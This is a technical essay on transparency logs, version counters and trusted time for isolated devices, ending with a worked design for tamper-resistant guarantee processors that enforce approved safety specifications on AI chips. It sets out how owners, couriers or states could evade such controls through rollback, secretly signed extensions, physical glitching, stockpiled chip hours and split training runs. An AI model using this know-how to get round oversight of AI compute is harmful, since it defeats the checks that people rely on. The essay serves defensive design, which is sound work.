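The most useful remedy for the new program is to have longer-lasting keys sign new lists, as in TUF. The device starts with a root file that might name five root keys and require signatures from any three. The file also names the other keys that can sign the list of logs. To change the root keys, their holders create a second version of the root file. It needs signatures from three of the old keys, to show that the old holders agreed, and from the required number of new keys. If the holders have made four such changes by 2031, the device receives versions 2 to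 5, which fit easily on a memory stick, and checks each against the one before it. TUF ignores the expiry dates of the intermediate versions, so the device can catch up even if they expired years ago.

This works after five years if someone has kept every version. But nothing forces the person with the memory stick to bring the latest version, and the device can apply the last version's expiry date only if it knows the time. Root keys also remain dangerous after their holders retire them. A thief who obtains three keys from 2026 could sign a false version 2. A connected device already on version 5 would reject it, but the isolated device couldn't tell that it was false. The holders therefore have to destroy their old keys, or guard them for as long as any device might still trust them.

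TUF also lets the holders of the root keys bypass the logs. They could sign a list that contains only a log and witnesses they control, give it to one device, and approve whatever they like. To prevent this, the device could require proof that each new list had been logged and cosigned under the previous one. The holders would have to collect this proof while the previous witnesses were still operating. Five years later, the device could work through the lists in order, even if none of the original witnesses still existed.

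Another remedy is a validity period for each key. A list from 2031 could limit a log's key to checkpoints with cosignatures from before 2028. The program from 2026 would then pass, while an honestly dated checkpoint from 2030 under the same key would fail. As with Sigstore's timestamps, the device doesn't need its own clock for this. But a thief with retired keys can write an old date, so the dates are much more trustworthy if they come from several witnesses. A validity period also doesn't help the new program if the device still has the list from 2026, because that list can't contain a key created later.

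The people who maintain the lists should also be able to reverse their decisions. *Temporary rollback of recent Google log retirements* reports that Chrome's developers restored some retired Google logs while they investigated the effects of retiring them. This broke a rule that a retired log never becomes active again, and the developers warned that other programs might not handle the change. A device with that rule in permanent memory would have kept rejecting the restored logs.

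Someone can also obtain a fresh proof for the older program without changing the program itself. If the log still exists, they request a new inclusion proof and a checkpoint cosigned by its current witnesses. If the log has closed, the signer submits the old signature to a newer log. A fresh proof solves the TKey's problem, as long as someone with a connection obtains it before the customer checks the device. But a device with a list from 2026 accepts only the old proof, so a supplier that doesn't know how old a device's list is should provide both proofs.

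A quorum can also allow for the loss of some witnesses. One of Sigsum's test policies requires two cosignatures out of three for this reason. Suppose each witness has a 90% chance each year of keeping its key in service, independently of the others. Each then has a 59% chance of lasting five years, and the probability that at least two of three do so is

```
3 × 0.59² × 0.41 + 0.59³ ≈ 0.63
```

With three cosignatures required out of ten, the probability rises to about 99%. But monitors then need eight of the ten to guard against a split view, and they can't get eight once several witnesses have gone. Monitors would have to find out whether the missing witnesses destroyed their keys or might be cosigning a hidden version of the log.

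The calculation also assumes that witnesses keep the same key until they leave. If all ten follow IPng's plan and change their keys every year, none of the keys on the device will be in use after five years, whatever the quorum. The log itself can also disappear, so it helps that Sigsum's production policy accepts either of two logs.

Without a trustworthy new list, a device that fails closed must refuse the new program. It doesn't have to reject the programs it has already accepted, and it can continue to check old proofs against its old list. Existing systems handle a stale list in very different ways:

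| System | What happens when its list or keys are out of date |
|---|---|
| Chrome and Firefox | They stop requiring SCTs after 70 days |
| Chrome 53 and 54, before the correction | They rejected Symantec's new certificates ten weeks after the build date |
| Apple's devices | Apple's published policy doesn't appear to set a time limit |
| Apps with Google's frozen lists | They refuse certificates that have SCTs only from newer logs, but accept any otherwise valid certificate with SCTs from the mimics |
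| Isolated computer with a Sigstore trusted root file | It keeps accepting old files, refuses new ones after a change of keys, and misses revocations |
| Sigsum verifier with a named policy | It keeps accepting old proofs, and refuses new ones if too few cosignatures come from witnesses in the policy |
| ArmoredWitness | It keeps starting its installed firmware, but would refuse an update from a log with a different key |
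| Möller's signing application on the TKey | It refuses to sign if the proof doesn't satisfy its policy, and a new policy changes its signing key |

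## Old approvals, withdrawn approvals and unreliable clocks

A device with an up-to-date list of logs and witnesses can still accept software that it should refuse, because an inclusion proof stays correct even if the approver no longer approves the software.

Suppose an isolated controller in a factory runs only software that a safety board has approved and logged. The board approves version 5 in January, version 6 in March and version 7 in June, and the controller now runs version 7.

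In July, someone who knows of a flaw in version 5 brings that version back on a memory stick. Its signature and proof are as valid as they were in January. TUF's *Security*, a page about attacks on update systems, calls this a rollback attack.

In September, the board discovers a flaw in version 7 and withdraws its approval before a replacement is ready, but the proof for version 7 still passes the devices' check.

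In October, the board approves version 8, but the courier who carries data to the controller brings neither the new version nor the notice of withdrawal. The controller can't distinguish this from a month in which the board issued nothing. TUF calls this an indefinite freeze attack.

### Version counters

A device can prevent rollback by storing the highest version number it has run and halting if it is running an older version, as the ArmoredWitness does. The ArmoredWitness raises the stored number only after a successful start, so if an update crashes immediately, the device can still run the previous version.

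An attacker who could lower the number would defeat the check, so the ArmoredWitness stores the number in a Replay-Protected Memory Block (RPMB). This is an area of the storage chip that accepts a write only if it comes with a code computed from a secret key that the chip and the processor share. The chip also counts writes, so an attacker can't record an old write and send it again.

This protection has also had a flaw. According to Western Digital's *Replay Attack Vulnerabilities in RPMB Protocol Applications* (2020), the protocol "fails to ensure freshness of write requests and responses". An attacker who can interfere with traffic between the processor and the chip may be able to change what the memory holds without the trusted software noticing. Intel, Google, Samsung and Nvidia each registered a vulnerability. Software on the processor's side can work around the flaw, so the danger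 depends on how carefully each device handles startup and errors.

The number doesn't have to be the version number. According to Google, Android Verified Boot uses a separate rollback index, which rises when developers fix security flaws. A phone can therefore return to an older version if the newer one fixed no security flaw. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* requires a rising number in the signed description of every update and suggests using the date and time, which lets several people release updates without agreeing on the next number.

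A counter can't protect a device from an old version that is still newer than the one it has installed. An early draft by Moran describes an attack on a device that has been offline for a long time. If the factory's controller had been in storage since January with version 5, an attacker could install version 6 in October, even though the board had replaced version 6 in June.

A thief with the signing key could also release a version with the highest number the counter can hold. A device that has run it will refuse every genuine update. TUF lists a similar "fast-forward" attack on its own version numbers. If a device refused to advance its counter by more than 100 at a time, a thief would need about 43 million updates to exhaust a 32-bit counter.

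### How the TKey log signer remembers

To avoid signing a forked log, Möller's application for the Tillitis TKey keeps the last checkpoint it signed in ordinary flash memory.

Flash memory starts as all ones. Software can turn a one into a zero at any time, but turning zeros back into ones requires erasing a whole block of 4,096 bytes, and each block is guaranteed to survive only about 100,000 erasures. The application divides its 128 KiB into 2,048 records of 64 bytes. A record for a checkpoint looks like this:

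```
size and root hash of the log        40 bytes
HMAC, made with the app's secret     16 bytes
state (unused, valid or obsolete)     8 bytes
```

To store a new checkpoint, the application writes the next record and then overwrites the HMAC and state of the previous one with zeros. If the power fails between these two steps, two valid records remain, and the application uses the one with the larger log when it restarts. It writes the records in circular order, so it erases each block only once every 1,984 updates. At one update every ten seconds, the memory would last about 60 years.

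The application derives its signing key from the device's secret and a random number stored in the first record. Someone who erases the whole memory to remove the application's last checkpoint also erases this number. The application then generates a new number and derives a different signing key, which can't be used to forge the old log.

Möller concedes that physical access defeats this design. Suppose an attacker copies the memory when the log has 1,000 entries, lets the application sign a checkpoint at 1,100, and then writes the copy back. The old record has a correct HMAC because the application made it. The application will now sign a different log of 1,100 entries, and the TKey has no other counter that would reveal the rollback.

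A log operator with a locked server room can probably accept this risk. But for a device that has to be secure against its owner, copying and restoring the memory is an obvious attack. Some processors have fuses, which are connections that software can permanently burn out, and a device can burn one for each new security version. The number of fuses is limited, so they are better suited to version numbers, which change a few times a year, than to checkpoints.

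### What a remembered checkpoint adds

The factory's controller could also store the last checkpoint it accepted and require a consistency proof between that checkpoint and the next, which would in effect make the controller its own witness. Storing the checkpoint takes 40 bytes of protected memory. For a log of a billion entries, the proof adds at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes, to the bundle. The go command does the same check, but it stores the checkpoint in a file that its user can delete.

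Suppose the controller's stored checkpoint covers 8,000 entries, and thieves then steal the log's key and enough witness keys to satisfy the controller's policy. If they change any of those entries, no consistency proof can connect their version to the checkpoint, and the controller rejects it. They can still keep the genuine entries and add a false approval as entry 8,001 of a private copy. As with the go command, they then have to keep supplying the controller from that copy, which is easy if one of them is the courier.

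A remembered checkpoint doesn't prevent rollback. Anyone can request a new inclusion proof for version 5 under today's checkpoint, and it will pass, so the controller still needs a version counter. It also needs an authorised way to start again if the log closes or loses data, as Venafi's did. Otherwise it will refuse every later approval.

### Why withdrawal is harder

The board can log a signed notice that it has withdrawn version 7. Suppose the approval is entry 8,000, the notice is entry 9,000, and the log now has 10,000 entries. The inclusion proof for the approval contains at most 14 hashes, and the device cannot tell from them whether a notice exists. A dishonest courier can therefore deliver the approval and withhold the notice.

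To confirm that no notice was logged after the approval, the controller would have to read every later entry. This is practical for a small log used for nothing else. Ten thousand entries of Sigsum's size take up 1.28 megabytes, so the courier could bring the whole log. The controller would compute the root hash, compare it with a cosigned checkpoint, and search for the notice's checksum. If the board always uses the same wording, the controller can compute that checksum in advance. A log shared with millions of other users would be too long to check this way, so the controller would need something shorter.

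One option is a revocation list, a numbered and signed list of everything the board has withdrawn. At 32 bytes per checksum, a thousand withdrawals take up 32 kilobytes. The controller stores the highest list number it has seen and rejects older lists, but it keeps accepting version 7 until a list banning that version arrives. The board can also state in each approval which list the controller must already have. Installing version 8 would then require the list that bans version 7, but a courier who wanted to keep version 7 could still leave it in place by bringing neither.

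The board could instead put an end date on every approval and withdraw one by not renewing it. A controller cut off from news would then eventually stop. TUF's page states this as a principle: "Trust should expire if it is not renewed." In TUF's specification, an automated process regularly signs a short dated statement that identifies the current version of the signed lists. Uptane, a standard for updating car software, recommends that such statements expire after about a day, while the file that names the main keys can last a year.

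Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular statements "heartbeats" and describes them as the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a fairly narrow threat. That view is reasonable for a laptop that moves between networks, but one person may control everything that reaches an air-gapped device, so a freeze is one of the easiest attacks there.

If approvals expire, someone has to keep renewing them for as long as anyone uses the device. If the board dissolved, every controller would stop. Moran and colleagues therefore advise that when a business stops issuing updates, its last valid firmware should have no expiry date.

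A map can prove the current status directly. It is a hash tree like a log's, except that the hash of a name determines where the entry goes. In the eight-entry tree used earlier, suppose the hash of the name "controller software" begins with the bits 101, which is 5 in binary. Its status can only be in position 5. The hashes h4, n67 and n0123 prove what that position contains, which might be "version 7, approved", "version 7, withdrawn" or nothing. Real maps can have 2²⁵⁶ positions, nearly all empty. The device can calculate the hashes of empty branches itself, so a proof from a map with a million names needs only about 20 other hashes.

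Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses could cosign snapshots of a whole directory of keys, such as those published by the CONIKS system, so that clients could check whether a certificate is still current. Unlike a log's entries, a directory's values can change, so an ordinary consistency proof can't show that the operator changed only what it should have, and someone has to check the actual changes. A snapshot from August proves only what the status was in August, so a courier can hide a September withdrawal by bringing the old snapshot.

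### What an isolated device can know about time

Expiry dates and snapshots protect a device only if it can tell roughly what the date is. As Uptane explains, a clock that is too far ahead makes valid updates look expired, and one that is too far behind lets an attacker replay old ones. The available sources of time prove different things:

| Source | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
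| Battery-backed clock | How much time has passed since someone set it, if nobody has disturbed it | Whether someone removed the battery or reset the clock |
| Timestamp authority | The signed data existed at the stated time | How long ago that was |
| Timestamped cosignature | The witness had seen this version of the log, and no larger one, at the stated time | How long ago that was, and how much the log has grown since |
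| Roughtime | A server signed the time after the client asked for it | How long the answer took to arrive, which only the client can measure |

All the signed times depend on the signers being honest. Moran and colleagues require a secure local clock to keep moving forwards through power cuts and firmware updates. Ordinary inaccuracy hardly matters, since a quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses about ten minutes a year. An owner who stops the clock for a year is a much bigger problem. Uptane advises against using GPS as a secure time source, because attackers often fake its civilian signals. Moran and colleagues also mention showing the expiry date to users, who usually know what day it is. This helps only if the user wants protection, so it is useless when the device is supposed to restrain the user.

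A cosignature dated 1 October 2026 from an honest witness shows that this date has passed. The year could already be 2031, because the bundle may have been stored for five years before it reached the controller. The controller can therefore use signed dates to move its clock forwards, but not to work out how far behind it still is. If an approval ended on 1 September, the controller will refuse it after receiving any signed date in October. A dishonest courier can prevent this by bringing only files from August or earlier.

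*Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows a witness that uses the quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44 signature to set a cosignature's time to zero if it doesn't claim to have signed the largest version of the log it has seen. A device that relies on dates has to ignore these cosignatures when it sets its clock.

A thief with a witness's key could also date a cosignature 2099 and make every approval look expired. If the controller has three dated cosignatures and at most one comes from a dishonest witness, it can safely use the middle date, because that date is either honest or falls between two honest ones. Uptane resets a car's clock to a minimal value when the time source's key changes. This repairs the damage after a theft, but the car accepts old dates until it receives a new time.

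For some purposes, a device can count the hours it has been running instead of relying on dates. It can keep the count in the same protected memory as its version counter and treat an approval as valid for 2,000 hours of operation. An owner gains nothing by removing a battery or switching the device off, because the count pauses.

### A random number carried by courier

In Roughtime, which Uptane allows cars to use, the client sends a random number and the server signs it together with the time. Nobody could have known the number beforehand, so the answer can't be an old one. Syta and colleagues built a similar service that, every ten seconds, collects the numbers clients have sent, puts them in a hash tree, and has witnesses cosign the root and the time.

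Syta and colleagues designed their service for connected computers, but a courier can take the place of the network:

1. The controller generates a random 32-byte number, stores it and starts a timer.
2. The courier takes the number to a connected computer and sends it to the service.
3. The service returns the cosigned time and an inclusion proof for the number.
4. The courier brings this answer back to the controller.
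5. The controller checks the signatures and the proof, and then deletes the number so that nobody can use the same answer twice.

If T is the time in the answer and a is the time on the controller's timer, then

```
T ≤ present time ≤ T + a
```

Suppose the controller generates its number on Monday at 9:00, the service answers on Tuesday at 15:00, and the courier returns on Wednesday at 9:00. The timer shows 48 hours, so the controller can place the current time between Tuesday at 15:00 and Thursday at 15:00, even if its own calendar was years out of date. If the power fails during the trip and stops the timer, the controller has to start again with a new number.

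The courier could bring today's time along with last year's revocation list. The approver should therefore sign the random number together with the number of the current list, or the list should have a date that the controller can compare with T. Alternatively, the random number could be entered in the log itself, and any checkpoint that includes it must then be newer than the number. If the courier brings the whole log up to that checkpoint, the controller can check for itself that the board had not logged a withdrawal by then.

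One trip can serve many devices. In *Uptane Implementation Specification*, Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues describe a design for cars in which the main computer sends the time server a list with one token for each of the car's computers. The server signs the whole list with the time. A courier could collect the numbers from a room full of controllers in the same way.

The method depends on good random numbers. If the courier can predict the next one, or restart the controller so that it repeats an old one, he can collect answers in advance and deliver them later. He can also refuse to make the trip, which cryptography cannot prevent.

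### How long to tolerate silence

The designers must therefore decide how long the controller may run without a fresh answer. Suppose the limit is 30 days, counted from when the controller generated the last number to receive an answer. If the board withdraws version 7 just after that answer and the courier never returns, the controller can run the flawed version for almost 30 more days. A shorter limit reduces this risk but stops legitimate work more often.

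Suppose a courier makes a same-day trip every week, and each trip fails with a probability of 5%, independently of the others:

| Longest tolerated silence | Failed trips in a row that stop the controller | Expected stops |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 1 | Two or three a year |
| 15 days | 2 | One in about eight years |
| 29 days | 4 | One in about 3,000 years |

By this calculation, a one-month limit causes very few stoppages compared with a two-week limit. But failures often have a common cause, such as a strike, a war, or an outage at the answering service. Four failed trips in a row are then much more likely than the table indicates, and every controller that depends on the same service may stop at once. A short limit also lets whoever runs that service shut down all the controllers by not answering.

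Signing the answers has a similar trade-off. Uptane points out that short expiry times are cumbersome when the signing key is offline, because someone has to fetch it for every renewal. Longer expiry times let people keep the key offline but give an attacker more time to withhold news.

If an abrupt halt could injure someone when the limit passes, the controller could finish its current job, or keep running the installed version while refusing new software and new kinds of work. Any such exception would help an attacker who wants to keep the flawed version 7 running, so designers should probably allow only the functions that people's safety depends on.

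## How isolated AI hardware could check that an approval was logged

In the factory example, a board approves each version of the software. On the AI hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, people would approve only a specification and a proof checker, so one bad approval could let any number of bad programs run.

### Who may change a chip's rules

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provable contract" for the rule that such hardware enforces. Before the hardware allows an action, it checks signatures, proofs or similar evidence against a formal specification. This evidence could include proof of public logging. A "provable meta-contract" limits how people can change other contracts, for instance by requiring every contract to obey local laws.

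Dalrymple and colleagues define a safety guarantee relative to a model of the world, so an approval has to cover that model too. If someone swapped it for a model in which a toxic chemical was harmless, a correctly working checker could accept a valid proof for a program that releases the chemical. The definition does not include a way for a chip to determine which specification, world model and verifier people had approved.

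Three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, go into more detail. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small processor that monitors the data going in and out and can stop the AI chip from working. The power to set its rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual and suggests working on simpler measures in parallel, such as licences that chips can check offline.

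In Dalrymple's original concept, the rules would also have limited what future rules could do, so that no update could, for example, make chips report on their users. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible for early versions. Someone would have to formally define terms such as "backdoor", and firmware that nobody could correct later would have to enforce the definitions. Without such restrictions, the main protection against a bad update is the signatures it needs.

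*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program for checking those signatures. The device hashes the new firmware, counts the valid signatures from different authorised signers, and accepts the update once it has k of them. An update can also change the list of signers or k. The program doesn't check for public logging.

### An extension signed in secret

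*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) analyses how states could share control of the updates. In its basic arrangement, every member of a small group of major states must sign each update, which expires after, say, three months. Fewer states, perhaps a majority or even just one, can extend the current version, so that no state can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign a new version.

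If one signature is enough to extend an update, a state can cheat. Suppose the states learn of a new danger and all sign a stricter update. One of them can secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres, because the devices there can't detect that a newer update exists.

The report considers three remedies. Requiring more signatures for an extension would let a few states coerce the others by withholding their signatures. Chips could report which version they run, but a state could claim some chips were lost in transit and move them to a secret data centre. Each state could also keep its signing key in a tamper-proof device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. The report leaves the details of this last remedy to further research and doesn't propose a public log in its analysis of updates.

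If chips accepted an extension only with proof that it had been logged, the other states could find it in the log. They would have to trust enough of the witnesses, but not one another's signing devices. The cheating state could still use its extension until the others reacted.

Logging also makes it easier to show that a state has not approved something. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves a state signed an update, but proving it did not sign one would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key. If chips ignore unlogged updates, nobody needs that proof, because a secret signature has no effect. Petrie and colleagues also want states to be able to show that they have issued no operating licence for a missing chip. If the chip accepts only logged licences, the absence of a log entry would show this.

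The third report's simple model of two rival states gives an idea of what early detection is worth. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1, winning an AI race has a value of U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0. If p is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the probability that the first state to cheat wins, cheating doesn't pay as long as

```
U × (1 − p) × q < 1
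```

With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the agreement is stable if q is below 0.74. The faster the other side notices a secret extension, the lower q is, so a log that exposed one within days would help. But the limit depends heavily on how much the states want to win, and it falls to 0.56 with U = 2.

### Logging checks for AI systems today

Petrie and colleagues suggest building the guarantee processor from an open-source security-chip design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, but don't mention a logging check when they recommend these designs. NVIDIA's check for AI clusters is in its software tool `aicr`, not in a chip, and relies on Sigstore's trusted root file.

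A company with a private Sigstore service can give the tool a second root file. The tool uses this file alongside the public one, so a package that appears only in the company's own log can also pass. This is convenient for a company checking its own work, but a chip meant to restrain its owner must not let the owner add a log that nobody else reads.

The unfinished *boot-transparency* library, with its quorums of signers and witnesses and its minimum version, comes closest to what a chip would need.

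### A worked design

The following design combines the parts described so far and is not an existing product. "The chip" means the guarantee processor beside an AI chip.

An AI cluster has no network connection, and a courier visits every 90 days. Three authorities in different countries approve specifications and checkers, and the chip requires signatures from any two of them. There is one log, used for nothing else, and five witnesses, of which three must cosign. An approval's log entry has these fields:

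```
type            approval
number          12
specification   hash of the safety specification
world model     hash of the model that it refers to
checker         hash of the proof checker's program
scope           kinds of chip and kinds of work covered
expires         a date one year ahead
signatures      from at least two authorities
```

A single number covers the whole set, so nobody can combine a new specification with an old checker. The scope prevents anyone from training an AI model under a lenient specification meant for weather simulations.

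The chip also requires an approval to have been in the log for 14 days. The chip's trust policy sets this waiting period, because if the entry set it, a thief who forged an approval would set it to zero. To provide reliable dates, the log's operator adds the latest cosigned checkpoint to the log as an entry once a day.

The courier makes two trips. On the first, he collects a random number from the chip and has it entered in the log. A large cluster can combine the numbers from all its chips in a hash tree and log only the root. Two days later, he returns with a bundle that contains

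- every log entry since the last visit,
- the newest checkpoint, with the log's signature and at least three cosignatures,
- the approved specification, world model and checker, and
- any new AI programs with their proofs.

The entries should fit easily on a memory stick, even if thousands of them are other clusters' random numbers. The chip then makes these checks in order:

1. It refuses the bundle if more than 72 hours have passed since it generated its number.
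2. It verifies the signature and the cosignatures on the newest checkpoint.
3. It adds the new entries to the log as it was at the last visit, computes the root hash and compares it with the newest checkpoint. If the courier has left out an entry, the two don't match.
4. It looks for its own number among the new entries. If the number is there, the checkpoint is at most 72 hours old.
5. It applies any withdrawals signed by two authorities. It then selects the highest-numbered approval that covers its hardware and work, has two valid signatures, has passed the waiting period and hasn't expired. The number must not be lower than the one in its protected memory.
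6. It compares the hashes in that approval with the specification, world model and checker in the bundle.
7. It stores the new checkpoint and the approval's number, deletes its random number, and allows the cluster to work for 100 days, counted from when it generated the random number.
8. It runs the checker on each program's proof and refuses the programs that fail.

If any of the first six checks fails, the cluster can continue under its old permission until that runs out.

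### A normal update

The courier last visited on day 0, and approval 11 is in force. The chip generated its last random number on day −2, so the cluster may work until day 98.

On day 60, the authorities log approval 12, which contains a stricter specification. The courier collects a new number on day 88, has it logged on day 89 and returns on day 90. By day 89, approval 12 has been in the log for 29 days, so the chip accepts it and extends the cluster's permission to day 188.

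Each installed program also needs a proof that it meets the new specification. The operators should prepare these proofs during the waiting period, since a program that satisfied approval 11 may not satisfy approval 12. If they can't find a proof for an important program, the cluster can no longer run it, even though the program hasn't changed.

### A specification signed in secret

On day 70, a thief who has copied two authorities' keys signs approval 13, which has an empty specification. If he gives it to the courier without logging it, the chip won't find it in the log.

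If the thief logs the forged approval, the two authorities can see that an approval they never issued is in the log. They still have their keys and can log a withdrawal. The courier has to bring all the entries, so the chip receives the forged approval and its withdrawal together on day 90. The thief can also use the stolen keys to withdraw genuine approvals, which could stop the cluster but wouldn't let a bad program in.

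The thief needs a private copy of the log to hide approval 13 from the authorities. He has to start it from the checkpoint the chip stored on day 0, include the chip's new random number, and obtain the log's key and three cosignatures. If monitors require four cosignatures for the public log, at least two of the five witnesses have to be dishonest.

The two authorities might also have signed approval 13 deliberately. The third can't withdraw it alone, but it can publish what they have done before any chip accepts the approval. Whether that is enough depends on politics. If the design required all three signatures, two authorities couldn't issue an approval without the third, but any one of the three could block every update.

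### Old and withdrawn checkers

Suppose the checker in approval 9 had a flaw that let it accept some false proofs. An attacker tries to load that checker again, using its genuine log entry. The chip refuses because its protected memory contains the number 11, which is higher than 9.

A spare chip that has been in storage since approval 9 doesn't have this protection. But before it accepts a bundle, it has to read every later entry up to its own random number. It finds approvals 10, 11 and 12 and selects the newest one that has passed the waiting period.

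Suppose someone discovers a flaw in the current checker, from approval 11, and the authorities withdraw it on day 10. The cluster doesn't receive the notice until day 90. Until then, anyone who works inside the cluster and has heard about the flaw can write a program that exploits it. The authorities should therefore log the withdrawal without explaining the flaw, and publish the details only after the isolated clusters have had time to update. If the courier never returns, the cluster stops on day 98.

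The chip can also repair some of the damage. It keeps each program's proof and rechecks them all once it has a new checker. This removes any program that the old checker shouldn't have accepted, but the chip can't undo what such a program did in the previous 80 days.

### Two lost witnesses

One witness shuts down on day 20 and another on day 50. The other three cosign the day 89 checkpoint, so the chip accepts the bundle.

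Monitors can no longer get four cosignatures, so they require one from each of the three remaining witnesses. If the two lost witnesses destroyed their keys, a private checkpoint would also need cosignatures from all three, who would all have to be dishonest. If a thief copied the two keys before they were destroyed, he would need only one more cosignature. He could trick an honest witness into cosigning by showing it only his private copy of the log, but monitors would notice that this witness had stopped cosigning the public log.

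If a third witness fails, the chip refuses every new bundle and the cluster stops when its permission ends. If each witness has a 90% chance per year of keeping its key in service, as assumed earlier, there is a 67% chance that at least three of the five will last five years. The authorities therefore have to replace each lost witness promptly. They could log an entry that names the new witness, signed by all three authorities and cosigned under the old witness list. The chip would update its list when it reads the entry.

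### Weekly connections and permissions that lapse

An owner can block any shutdown message sent to a chip. As Petrie and colleagues explain, the only reliable off switch is therefore a permission that expires unless someone renews it. Petrie and Aarne propose licences that expire and specify the minimum firmware version a chip may run. A courier can deliver these licences, so they also work for air-gapped chips.

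A cluster that connects once a week can send its random number to the log directly and receive the evidence within minutes. Its permission can then be much shorter:

| | Courier every 90 days | Connection every week |
|---|---|---|
| Length of permission | 100 days | 10 days |
| Longest use of a withdrawn checker | Almost 100 days | Almost 10 days |
| Longest delay before a new approval takes effect | About 15 weeks | About 3 weeks |
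| Who can stop the cluster by withholding data | The courier, the log's operator or three witnesses | The network provider, the log's operator or three witnesses |
| Main way in for an attacker | Physical media | The network, every week |

The weekly connection is probably the better choice for most owners, except those who isolated the cluster to keep its AI models from being stolen or escaping. Petrie and Aarne suggest a compromise called a data diode, which lets licences in but no data out. This stops the chip from sending its random number, but someone could copy the number by hand, since 32 bytes take only 64 characters, or the chip could rely on its own clock.

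In the worked design, any cluster can renew its permission by having its number logged. A licence, by contrast, requires someone to decide that the cluster may continue, so a government can use it to punish a particular owner. The log's operator could refuse to log one cluster's numbers, but if the log accepts numbers anonymously, the operator can't tell which cluster a random number came from. An anonymous log would need some protection against spam.

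The permission also needs a timer that the owner can't stop. Petrie and Aarne point out that if chips counted hours of operation instead, an owner could leave them unused and save up the hours. An owner who expected stricter rules could store a thousand chips with 2,000 hours each and run them under the old rules years later. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a partial remedy.

### How the waiting period works

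Without a waiting period, a thief could log a forged approval and have a chip accept it the same day, so monitors would discover the attack only after it had succeeded. With 14 days' notice, they have a chance to stop it.

Petrie and Aarne use a similar delay for a different purpose. Suppose chips limit each training run to 10²⁶ operations. A developer could get around the limit by saving the half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as outside data. To slow this down, a chip could accept outside data only if its hash had been in a public blockchain for three months. They estimate that reaching 10²⁷ operations this way would then take at least 30 months.

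The chip measures the waiting period by comparing two dates from the log, so it doesn't need its own clock. One date comes from the first daily checkpoint that covers the approval, and the other from the newest checkpoint. Each checkpoint has at least three dated cosignatures. The chip uses the latest date from the older checkpoint and the earliest from the newer one, so witnesses can make an approval look older than it is only if all the cosigners of one checkpoint lie. One dishonest witness could delay an approval by giving a false date, but the courier can leave out that witness's cosignature if three others are available. The courier can't do this for the daily checkpoints, so the chip should ignore dates from any witness that the authorities have removed.

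If an approval is only five days old at the visit on day 90, the chip has to wait until the next visit, on day 180, to accept it. It would be simpler for the chip to accept the approval on day 90 and count the other nine days with its own timer, but the cluster is isolated during those days, so a withdrawal could not reach it. Because of this wait, a new approval can take 15 weeks to come into force.

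Withdrawals take effect immediately. If the authorities withdraw a checker and log its replacement on the same day, a cluster that connects weekly may have no usable checker for two or three weeks. An isolated cluster usually has a shorter gap or none, because by the time the courier arrives, the replacement has often been in the log long enough to be used.

The fourteen days are useful only if someone reads the log in that time. Cloudflare had to find the false certificates for its address among a vast number of others. But the authorities might issue only ten approvals a year, so a monitor could have a person examine each one.

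### The owner has the chip

Someone with physical possession of a chip can attack the check. A sudden change in voltage at the right moment can make a processor accept an invalid signature, and could presumably make it skip a logging check too. Petrie and Aarne describe defences such as running the same check on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. The enclosure can also destroy the chip or its keys when opened. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably break the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

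A public log doesn't prevent physical tampering, but it stops attackers from using a secretly signed approval, which is easy to copy and would otherwise work on every chip in the world. They would instead have to open thousands of enclosures without damaging the chips, and hide the work from inspectors. A company probably couldn't do this, but a state with a secret data centre might.

A firmware flaw is more dangerous because an attacker could exploit it on many chips at once. The third flexHEG report describes a state that uses such a flaw to free its own chips and then refuses to sign any update for the others. In the worked design, the other two authorities could still approve a fix.

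### Witnesses under the same government

If one government can give orders to three of the five witnesses, it can make them cosign a private version of the log. It might also control the log's operator and one of the authorities.

Sigsum's policies can deal with this by grouping witnesses. Suppose W1 and W2 are in one bloc of countries, W3 and W4 in a second, and W5 in a third:

```
group   bloc1    any   W1 W2
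group   bloc2    any   W3 W4
group   enough   all   bloc1 bloc2 W5
quorum  enough
```

The chip still requires three cosignatures, but now one has to come from each bloc. Möller's software converts such a policy into a short series of instructions for a very simple interpreter, so even a small chip can apply it. Monitors would also have to require W5's cosignature, or an attacker could show W5 only the private version.

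The drawback is that losing W5, or both witnesses in another bloc, stops every cluster. The third bloc could also shut the clusters down by ordering W5 to stop. A second witness in that bloc would protect against accidents but not against such an order. States that don't trust one another may still prefer this risk to that of secret approvals, because everyone would notice a shutdown.

### When refusal stops vital work

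A hospital or power company might depend on a cluster whose permission has run out because of a strike or war. For such cases, Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline ruleset, a limited set of uses that a chip always allows. It could cover small clusters with little outside bandwidth, or particular AI models that the authorities have found safe. The third report suggests applying the strict rules mainly to chips for AI research and letting chips that run finished models fall back on the baseline.

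The baseline is hard to correct later, because an owner who wants to keep a loophole can refuse every update and wait for the permission to lapse. Petrie and colleagues also warn that people may discover a model's dangers only long after its release. The baseline should therefore allow as little as possible. It might allow the hospital's existing diagnostic model, for example, but no new training.

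### Emergency overrides

Sometimes the authorities can't wait 14 days, for instance when they need to replace a flawed checker. The chip could accept an emergency approval immediately if all three authorities had signed it, but it would still require the log entry and the cosignatures. A thief would need three keys instead of two, and monitors would still see the entry, although perhaps too late to act.

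An override for when the log is unavailable is much riskier. An isolated chip can't tell whether the log has failed or the courier just hasn't brought the evidence of logging. If three signatures were enough without logging, anyone who had them could claim that the log was down, which would make all the other checks pointless.

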